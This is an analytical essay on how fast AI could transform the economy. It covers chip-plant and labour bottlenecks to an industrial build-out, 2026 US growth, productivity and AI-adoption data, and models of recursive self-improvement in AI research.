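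The twelvefold estimate also leaves out the shortage of machines. In the standard formula, where labour earns two thirds of income, quadrupling effective labour with the same capital multiplies output by only 2.5. If better firms then triple output, the total gain is 7.6 times, and if they multiply it by 1.7, the total is 4.3 times. Even these figures are probably too high for heavy industry, which a robot build-out needs most, because many steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night. The gain could be larger in poor countries, where many workers have little training, were it not for bad roads and unreliable power.

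Even a much smaller gain would change the path of growth. If output tripled over five years, it would grow by about 25% a year. The gain happens only once, because people can't keep getting better at following instructions, but it would come when the economy most needed more machinery and power stations. It would also make the whole rise smoother by increasing output before robots were common.

### Which delays lead to a later jump

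The effect of a delay depends on what people can build during it. If thousands of robots and factories stand idle because one input is missing, they can all start work when that input arrives, and output jumps. But if the delay stops people from building them, growth starts later, without the jump.

#### Chip plants and long-lead equipment

Robots need chips, and chip plants are slow to build. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, describes the process. An advanced plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it takes 12 to 18 months to deliver one. Engineers then typically spend another one or two years on trial production before enough of the chips work. Even an AI that understood each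 result instantly would have to wait for it, because a wafer can take months to pass through the plant's thousands of steps.

The engineer estimates that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% to at most 18.2% over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. At those rates, capacity would be 65% larger after three years instead of 48%. The essay calls this estimate a guess. It also covers no more time than building one plant takes, so it is good evidence for a slow start but weak evidence about what happens after the first new plants open.

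In a forum comment posted as djbinder, Binder replies that an industry can make up for long lead times by expanding more, since a company can start ten plants at once even if it can't finish a three-year project in one year. Under the formula for construction delays, if every machine in the economy took three years to put to use, a growth rate that would otherwise be 0.80 would fall to 0.31, which is still about 36% a year. Binder hasn't studied the chip industry in detail, and he accepts that growth could suffer badly for a while if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes.

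A lack of money shouldn't keep companies from building more chip plants. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that about $6 billion of TSMC's past spending on plants would support $200 billion of 2025 revenue for Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes. If plants are the bottleneck in such a profitable supply chain, investors can afford to fund many more of them.

The first robots might not need very many chips either. If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power is right, one server with eight AI chips could run about 30 robots at once. The 20 million robots in Binder's fourth year would then need about 670,000 servers. At Binder's hardware price of $275,000 each, these would cost about $180 billion, slightly less than the estimate of Nvidia's revenue for 2025. But AI doing office work would need the same chips, and hundreds of millions of robots would need many times more. A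 chip shortage would probably become severe several years into the build-out, or immediately if the software were much less efficient than this estimate assumes.

Output would more likely rise late but steeply than jump when new chip plants opened. It would jump if manufacturers kept making robot bodies during the shortage, but firms can see a chip plant being built years before it opens, and most would time their orders to match.

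#### Leftover human tasks

Some tasks might take years to automate, but Binder replies that the people freed from every other task could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and he expects the last tasks to be automated by then.

The argument is cautious in one respect, because it works even if extra output from the automated tasks can't make up at all for a shortage in the task people still do. Suppose working time is split equally among 20 tasks. Once machines do 19 of them, everyone can move to the last, which then has 20 times as many workers. In Binder's August account, the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes two. At that pace, 20-fold growth would take between ten and eleven years.

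But it also assumes that everyone can do the remaining task. If only half of the displaced workers could, production could grow about tenfold. If only a tenth could, production could grow less than threefold, and it would reach that limit after about five years. The last tasks might well be ones that need long training, such as repairing unusual machinery, so the limit could come much earlier than Binder suggests.

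Tasks that still need people barely slow growth until output reaches the limit they set. After that, output can grow only as fast as people get better at those tasks or more people learn them. Of the possible delays, this one is the most likely to lead to a sudden jump when it ends, but only if owners keep adding machines they can't yet use fully, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

#### Reorganising firms

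New technology often spreads slowly because firms have to change how they work. Erdil and Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the Industrial Revolution resulted from many changes that depended on one another, and that more horsepower was only one of them. They expect AI to be one part of a similarly broad change.

Binder thinks diffusion could delay an industrial explosion by only a few years, which he considers trivial compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, since a firm could simply give them jobs. He notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

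Adoption delays of a few years have little effect on when the automated economy arrives, but they affect how suddenly growth comes. When some firms adopt in the first year and others in the tenth, the gains arrive gradually. If AI workers are as easy to hire as Binder thinks, many firms can adopt at the same time, and most of this smoothing disappears.

His seeding model supports a stronger reply. New companies can build automated factories from scratch while old firms carry on as before, as long as those firms sell them steel and machine tools. Slow adoption elsewhere then acts like a low s, which delays the rise without making it much more gradual. The new factories would still depend on suppliers, power grids and ports that old organisations run, so slow adoption would affect them to some extent.

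#### Regulation

Permits and safety rules slow both construction and the use of robots. Binder's figures already include the ordinary effect of such rules, because his data describe American industry as it operated in 2017. New rules could have a much larger effect. Binder replies that if one American state kept robots out through regulation, the factories would move to another state, and that countries face the same competition. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that an AI boom that includes building many more chips and factories would involve China and the Gulf states more heavily, since they have strong industry and looser rules.

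In the seeding formula, a small exception to a ban on automated factories could matter a lot. If the only country without a ban produced 1% of world output and invested a fifth of its own output in the factories, it alone would double world output in 11.5 years. The first doubling would take 3.9 years if every country invested a fifth, so the ban would delay it by less than eight years.

But by then the country would have to contain as much industry as the whole world has today, and enough land, energy and ore to support it. It would also need foreign chips and machine tools to start, and other governments could refuse to sell them. The calculation is a good argument against relying on a ban in a few large countries, but it doesn't reliably predict what one small country could do.

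Uneven rules would mostly delay growth and concentrate it in certain places. But a ban on using robots that had already been built would leave them idle, so lifting it would increase output at once.

#### Choosing not to build

Governments might agree to forbid an industrial explosion altogether, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, as with a deal to limit growth. Binder adds that the United States and China would have to stop and also prevent every other country from developing or importing the robots and AI.

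Binder warns that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But the advantage is much smaller at first. In the seeding model with 10% investment, a country that starts two years before an equal rival has 13% more output when the rival begins, 59% more three years later, and about 3.3 times as much in the long run. Governments would therefore have time to notice a violation and respond before the advantage became decisive.

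The bottlenecks that slow the build-out would also make it easier to detect. Power stations and chip plants are hard to hide, and very few companies make the most advanced equipment. Binder is right that the temptation to break the agreement would last as long as the agreement did, but a country that gave in would still need years, and probably foreign suppliers, to benefit.

If the agreement lasted, there would be no industrial explosion. If it collapsed after ten years, AI and robot designs might have improved enormously, and growth would be faster than if the build-out had begun earlier. But the factories would still have to be built. With the production methods in Binder's model, energy output would still take more than two years to double, so the collapse would lead to a steep rise over several years rather than an overnight jump.

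## What AI has done to output so far

Binder's build-out starts when machines can do all the work. At the end of 2026 they still can't, so the economic data cover only the earlier stage, in which Christiano expects AI to raise growth visibly and Yudkowsky expects it to make little difference. The most detailed figures come from the United States.

### Investment and growth

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second. The government had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a blog post, breaks the revised figure down by type of spending.

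| Type of spending | Contribution to 4.3% growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.78 |
| Fixed investment | 2.10 |
| Change in inventories | 1.64 |
| Government | 0.97 |
| Exports minus imports | −3.21 |

The post adds fixed investment to inventories and concludes that investment supplied 87% of growth. By the same method, consumer spending supplied 65% and government spending 23%, for a total of 175%. The shares exceed 100% because they include spending on imports, which statisticians subtract separately. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion but American GDP rises by only $4 billion.

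*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that imports of computer chips and other AI goods surged in the quarter. Imports of all kinds subtracted about 2.6 percentage points from growth, while business investment added a little over 2. If half of the extra imports were AI equipment, that equipment offset about 1.3 points of the gain from investment, and AI investment directly added less than one point to American growth. Its contribution to world output was larger, because the chips count as output in the countries that make them.

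The boom has also displaced other investment. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while housing investment fell by 3.3%. *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* (The National Memo), a commentary on the same figures, adds that spending on other types of equipment has barely risen in two years and that some businesses can't find construction workers. Prices for computers and related equipment, which had been falling for decades, rose at a 13.1% rate. Binder expects such a rise early in an industrial build-out, although the current build-out began without robots.

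The National Memo argues that AI also lifts consumption, because wealthier households are spending their stock-market gains. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8% rate in the first estimate, but workers' total inflation-adjusted pay rose only 0.9% over the year. The explanation is plausible, but the stock-market gains reflect what investors expect AI to earn, and those expectations could be wrong.

### Productivity

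A data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody uses it, so output per hour of work is a better measure of whether AI is useful. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) cites figures from the same agency showing that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. As a result, an hour of work produces almost 5% more than it would have at the earlier rate.

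AI can't explain all of this improvement, because almost three years of the period had passed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Productivity growth has not clearly sped up as AI has spread, as the latest year's growth was close to the average since 2019. The agency published its figures before the upward revision to GDP, which might add about a quarter of a percentage point to the yearly rate.

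The quarterly figures are too erratic to show a small effect. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, and the agency revised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. That revision is as large as the difference between the two long-term averages. AI could be adding half a percentage point to annual growth without anyone being able to isolate it in these data.

### How many firms use AI

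The most regular evidence on adoption is a Census Bureau survey that asks American firms every two weeks whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the period ending on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that tracks the survey. The Bureau's own *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17% to 20% between December and early May, so adoption appears to have kept rising since.

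Older figures from this survey aren't comparable with newer ones. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. Before that, it asked only about AI use in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that joins the two series would show a jump in adoption caused by the change in wording.

Other surveys give much higher numbers, mainly because they count different things.

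| Who uses AI | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American firms | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| American firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| American firms with at least 250 employees | six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms in four rich countries, according to their executives | published February 2026 | 69% |

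The weighted figure comes from a Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and the figure for large firms comes from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The figure for individuals comes from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The last row comes from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

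None of these shares measures how much work AI does. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If everyone worked 40 hours a week and AI doubled what they got done in 1.5 of them, output would rise by less than 4%. Every firm could therefore adopt AI with only a modest effect on output, or adoption could stop rising while existing users came to rely on AI far more.

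### From written code to released software

Programming is the best place to follow a gain from one task to a finished product, because AI is more advanced there than in most work and every step leaves a record. Developers save small sets of changes, called commits, and bundle them into pull requests, which colleagues review before adding them to the product. They then package versions of the product for users, called releases.

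*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

The doubling includes changes that affected the whole company. When He and colleagues compared each developer with others in the same month, they estimated that output with AI was 1.46 times what it would be without it, which they treat as their main result. Two other methods gave an average effect of only 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with experience. Output rose by about 12% when a developer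 started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months.

The extra code created a queue for review, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though gradual damage could still appear later.

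This company was close to a best case because it put no limit on spending for AI tools, and spending on the main one rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The gain was small and uncertain in code that predated 2022. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the comparison wasn't a randomised trial. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how much the changes were worth to customers.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a larger study that follows code further towards those customers. It tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each AI user with a similar developer from one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work alone.

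| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI's effect shrinks at every stage, and again after release. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

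Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. This is direct evidence of weak links and is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks in general.

The study relies mainly on public projects and leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where AI may save the most. Matching can't remove every difference between people who adopt AI and people who don't. The 0.25 figure reflects current ways of working and could change if AI's code needed less review.

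Even if the 30% gain applied everywhere, it would hardly show in national statistics. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so 30% more releases, each worth as much as before, would give GDP a one-time increase of 0.6%. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, which is smaller than the latest revision to a single quarter's growth rate (0.9 points).

### From firms to the economy

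Surveys of whole companies also show gains shrinking between the individual and the organisation. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Of these, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The share reporting added profit was down from 39% the year before, while the share whose organisations were at least expanding AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%.

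These answers are opinions, and people find it hard to judge their own productivity. Profit is also an imperfect guide to output. If every law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time and competition forces them to cut their fees, clients gain but the firms' profits stay flat. So the survey is better evidence that companies haven't yet captured large gains than that nobody has.

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives directly about productivity, and nine in ten said AI had made no difference to it at their firms over the previous three years. They also reported no effect on employment. The survey was published in early 2026, so it mostly covers tools weaker than today's.

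Output statistics may miss some gains. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had built software with AI agents instead of buying it. Statisticians value software that a firm makes for itself mainly by what it costs to make. When a firm replaces a $1 million software purchase with a program it builds for $50,000, measured output can fall even though the firm has the software it needs.

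AI developers' revenue is still well below $1 trillion a year, which is about 1% of world output. It also can't simply be added to GDP, because much of it comes from other businesses. If an insurer pays $1 million for AI and produces no more than before, the developer's output rises by $1 million and the insurer's falls by the same amount. Revenue is useful mainly for its growth rate. If developers' sales started at $100 billion and tripled every year, they would reach $24 trillion in five years, enough to dominate world growth. If they grew 30% a year, they would reach only $370 billion.

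### Why the gains might come late

The economist Robert Solow noted the same pattern in 1987, when he remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A major new technology requires firms to retrain people and redesign their work. This takes money and time, but national accounts don't count most of what it creates as output.

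A firm whose 100 workers together make $100 of goods an hour might assign ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to $90 an hour while hours worked stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. When the redesign is finished, all 100 return to production and make $115 an hour. Measured productivity has followed a J-shaped curve, rising 28% from its low point, although the firm is only 15% more productive than when it started.

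Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that including the unrecorded investment associated with computers would put the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure. If AI follows the same pattern, measured output will understate AI's value at first and later exaggerate how fast AI is improving. Growth could then look more abrupt than the change in technology behind it. However, firms would finish reorganising at different times, which would spread the rise over years.

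Electricity took longer still, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. They reached about half only around 1920. Many owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. The bigger gain came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories.

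Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David credited electric motors with roughly half of that increase. A repeat of this history would put AI's main gains in the 2050s or 2060s and leave growth far below 30% even then. But factory owners had to wait for old buildings to wear out, and companies adopting software don't. At the company He and colleagues studied, code changes doubled within nine months of adoption. Robots and automated factories would resemble electrification more closely.

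So far, American productivity has not shown the dip that the J-curve predicts. AI's early gains may have offset the cost of reorganising, or few firms may have started to reorganise. The survey evidence favours the second explanation, since executives use AI for so few hours. The J-curve is a reason to expect some delay, but it doesn't prove that large gains are coming, because a technology that never raises productivity also begins with costs and no visible benefit.

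### What people expect next

The executives in *Firm Data on AI* expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years than it had over the last three. On average, they predict that it will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, while cutting employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain works out to slightly less than half a percentage point a year, and about half of it would come from employing fewer people. If the forecast held for the whole economy, productivity growth of 2% would become about 2.5%.

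Executives have been fairly good at predicting adoption over short periods. The Federal Reserve notes that at the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and actual use matched those plans by the end of June. Their forecasts are a reasonable guide to what firms plan to do with current tools, but predicting the effect of AI that doesn't exist yet is much harder, so they are a poor guide to how firms would use a system that could replace most of their staff.

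The experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed also disagree most about the effect of such a system. A few more years of ordinary growth would therefore do little to settle their disagreement if AI during those years was still far less capable.

### Which accounts the figures fit

The evidence from software fits the weak-link account best, which predicted that gains would shrink between a task and a finished product. They shrank from 17.3 times to 1.3 times. The economy-wide figures fit nearly every account and contradict only the view that today's AI should already have pushed growth well outside its normal range.

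Investors are spending heavily on AI that can't yet do everything, which modestly supports Christiano's account. There is no sign yet of his main prediction, a four-year doubling of world output. But in the model where AI output triples every year, total output grows by only 2% in the first of the four years before the one-year doubling begins. Ordinary growth in 2026 is consistent with that path if the one-year doubling is still several years away. Yudkowsky also predicts ordinary growth, and the investment boom doesn't refute his account, because he makes no firm forecast of how much people will spend before takeoff.

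Flat output alongside fast-rising capability is expected both if gains come late and suddenly and if bottlenecks persist. The two cases should differ once AI takes over the last human step in a whole industry. If gains come suddenly, that industry's useful output should jump towards the level its automated steps already allow. If bottlenecks persist, output should rise only a little before reaching the next limit, such as customers' attention, and spending should shift towards whatever is still scarce.

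Software will probably provide the first clear test, and early signs point to persistent bottlenecks. When the company studied by He and colleagues moved most reviewing to AI, the number of code changes kept rising gradually. In the app marketplaces, more apps did not lead to more use. But people still reviewed two thirds of the company's changes, so neither case was fully automated.

The late jump in Korinek and Suh's model requires a large stock of idle machinery, so another sign of a sudden break would be data centres and robots standing partly idle while AI kept improving and their owners kept adding more. If the owners stopped adding more, idle machines would probably mean an ordinary investment bust. The rising price of computers in 2026 instead suggests that buyers want more than factories can supply.

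## What the economics implies for takeoff speed

Economic output could keep growing at its usual pace while AI research sped up enormously inside a few companies. The research happens on computers the companies already control, and an AI system can work on its successor even if nobody outside buys its services. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI software, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In their model the feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities, so AI's ability to improve AI could accelerate while GDP barely changed. They expect this mainly in work whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

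A fast takeoff therefore doesn't need economic growth to come first. But AI companies need chips, electricity and money from the rest of the economy, and how much they need largely determines whether AI research or economic output accelerates first.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Davidson's 2023 model, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of takeoff, used computing power to predict how much work AI could do. It covered AI research and the wider economy together. Several 2026 papers focus on the software part. Their central quantity is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

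Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work, so it takes as long as the last one. If r is above 1, the next doubling needs less than twice as much work, so it takes less time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

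Chan and colleagues put numbers on this with the research equation from growth theory, in which r equals λ/β. With full automation, the number of researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, A, so

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β).

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast. This assumes that r stays constant and nothing else limits progress.

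The table applies the same method to other values of r, with β set to 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the sixth doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Rise in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | 9 months | never | – |
| 1.0 | 100% | 4.5 months | never | – |
| 1.2 | 87% | 2.3 months | 2.6 years | 100,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 76% | 5 weeks | 1.4 years | 320-fold |
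| 1.9 | 54% | 6 days | 9 months | 13-fold |

The last column matters because software can't improve forever. As it approaches physical limits, r has to fall below 1, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. A 13-fold improvement seems much easier to achieve than a 100,000-fold one, so an r only slightly above 1 might never produce a tenfold acceleration.

The estimates of r are also very uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. The average λ of 1.40 is high, because λ is usually 1 or below in growth models to allow for duplicated work. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

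Chan and colleagues note that the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on more chips. This would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

Davidson's own forecast from March 2025 was more modest. He thought automating AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, though it might compress ten, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

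### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

AI doesn't have to do all the research for progress to feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies to partial automation. Progress accelerates without more chips or people if

r × x × 6.5 > 1,

where x is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. The 6.5 is the number of points AI gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They set r at 1, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

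One estimate is that each additional point in a model's capability score currently raises its users' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Staff at Anthropic, which develops Claude, later said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at about 9% per point, compounded.

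The 9% estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and staff time is only one input to research. If the true gain was twofold, the estimate falls to 4.4% per point. But the threshold depends on r. It would be 11% with an r of 1.4, and 8% with an r of 1.9, which is slightly below the 9% estimate. The conclusion that today's feedback is too weak is therefore reasonable but uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising.

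### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Whether this limits an intelligence explosion depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses 1% as much computing power as a full training run. A company with enough chips for one full run can do 100 experiments in the same time, whether it has a thousand researchers or ten million. More efficient software doesn't help, because it improves the experiments and the full runs in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion through software alone isn't possible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training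 runs.

However, developers can already predict some results for large systems from very small tests. Automated researchers might get better at this, or find more improvements that need few experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

Some ideas also work well only in large systems. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

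capability = training compute × the smaller of software quality and training compute.

If software quality and computing power are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising software quality to 1,000 changes nothing until computing power increases too. If computing power also rises to 1,000, capability jumps to a million. In that case, automating research would produce good ideas that couldn't be used until more chips were available. But past ideas may have favoured large systems only because developers were building larger ones every year. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for improvements that don't depend on larger systems.

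### Research tasks that people still do

The calculations with r start from full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead models AI gradually taking over research tasks, all of which are essential. It separates *capability*, the share of tasks AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

Neither greater capability nor greater efficiency is enough on its own. If AI becomes extremely efficient but people still have to do half the tasks, their work limits total output. With the elasticity of substitution used in the main calculation, 0.61, unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. If people had to do a tenth of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If AI is capable but inefficient, computing power limits how much work it can do. A company with 5,000 researchers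 and enough chips to run the equivalent of another 5,000 has at most 10,000 researchers' worth of effort, however many tasks AI can do.

Each kind of progress therefore has its own r, and both have to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). He bases the capability estimate on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and on how work is spread between short and long tasks. When he drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published studies, both values were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

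If r is 1.07 instead of the 1.4 behind the 17-month figure, the method used in the table implies that progress would take about seven years to become ten times as fast. Software efficiency would have to rise about 200 trillion-fold by then, and it would almost certainly reach some limit first. Progress that is only just self-sustaining could therefore speed up for years without compressing years of advances into months.

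The 1.07 is mainly an estimate of how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run, which determines the number of automated researchers. Most earlier estimates of r use the cost of training instead. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by up to a factor of ten, and Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his conditions hold. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both values are above 1.

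### How long each round of improvement takes

Ord argues that growth models leave out the *generation time*, the time it takes to make an improvement and start using it to make the next one. An AI agent might rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds. Improving a model's main training takes months, and developing the successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

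Training runs can now take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth about two weeks. If each doubling needed a new three-month training run, progress would never exceed 1.5 times its starting speed, and nine doublings would take about 29 months.

But a single run could bring more than one doubling, and developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. More efficient training can also shorten the runs. Ord expects the growth rate to rise as machines replace people in the loop, then level off when the generation time can't fall much further. Capability would keep growing exponentially at this higher rate until it approached some ceiling. The new rate might be two or a hundred times the old one, and his theory doesn't determine which.

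### Chips, electricity and money

AI research still depends on the economy even when software improves quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, divides recent growth in effective computing power into three parts. Each year, better hardware multiplies it by about 1.5, more investment by 2.5, and better algorithms by 3. Together these give about elevenfold growth. If investment stopped rising, growth would fall to 4.5-fold a year, even if hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same pace.

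Investment can't grow 2.5-fold every year for long in an ordinary economy. If companies spent $500 billion on AI hardware in one year, at that rate they would be spending almost $20 trillion four years later, about a fifth of today's world output. Cunningham and colleagues call this "running out of GDP." Progress will slow unless AI starts raising output within a few years or software takes over as the main source of progress.

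AI companies have so far paid for research mostly with investors' money, so a boom can continue for years before AI earns enough to support it. It can also end before anyone finds out whether the technology would have worked. Another obstacle is local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an Economist report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

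Hardware has its own feedback loop, because better chips make AI more useful and AI's earnings pay for more chips. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold and the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. 80,000 Hours says that each doubling of investment raised computing power fivefold, but its figures imply that computing power doubled nearly five times, which is about a 27-fold increase. The return was impressive, but it took forty years, and new chip plants still take years to build.

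### If output accelerates first

In Christiano's gradual takeoff scenario, AI, new technology and robots speed one another up over a period that 80,000 Hours puts at 5 to 20 years. AI research doesn't keep accelerating on its own, either because r is below 1 or because experiments need too many chips. Meanwhile, AI that still needs human help is useful enough to earn large sums, which pay for data centres, factories and eventually robots.

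Economic statistics would give years of warning. AI revenue would rise into the trillions, and then annual growth in total output would pass 5% and later 10%, well before output doubled in a single year. Governments would have time to respond over several budgets and probably an election or two.

In this case, economic gains help drive takeoff, because AI revenue pays for chips that help bring in more revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that leading companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. If revenue grows faster than the computing power behind it, this loop could keep strengthening. But software improved over the same period and many customers were trying AI for the first time, so the extra revenue didn't all come from extra chips. The supply of chips and electricity would determine how fast the loop runs.

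A two-year lead gives a country little advantage early on, but more as growth speeds up. When output grows by 3% a year, a country two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival produces 6% more. When output doubles every four years, the leader produces 41% more, and when it doubles every year, four times as much. That could decide a war if the leader turned its factories to making weapons. But the gap would open visibly over several years, and rivals could narrow it by buying the leader's products, copying its methods or investing more.

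### If AI research accelerates first

On the faster view, steady progress leads to an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an industrial explosion. The main assumptions are that AI can do essentially all AI research, that r stays well above 1 through many doublings, and that existing chips are enough for the experiments. This view also requires AI to become good at research before it can do most other jobs.

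In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Those forecasts are now more than a year old. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Even if AI can automate research by then, a low r could still keep that research from speeding up much.

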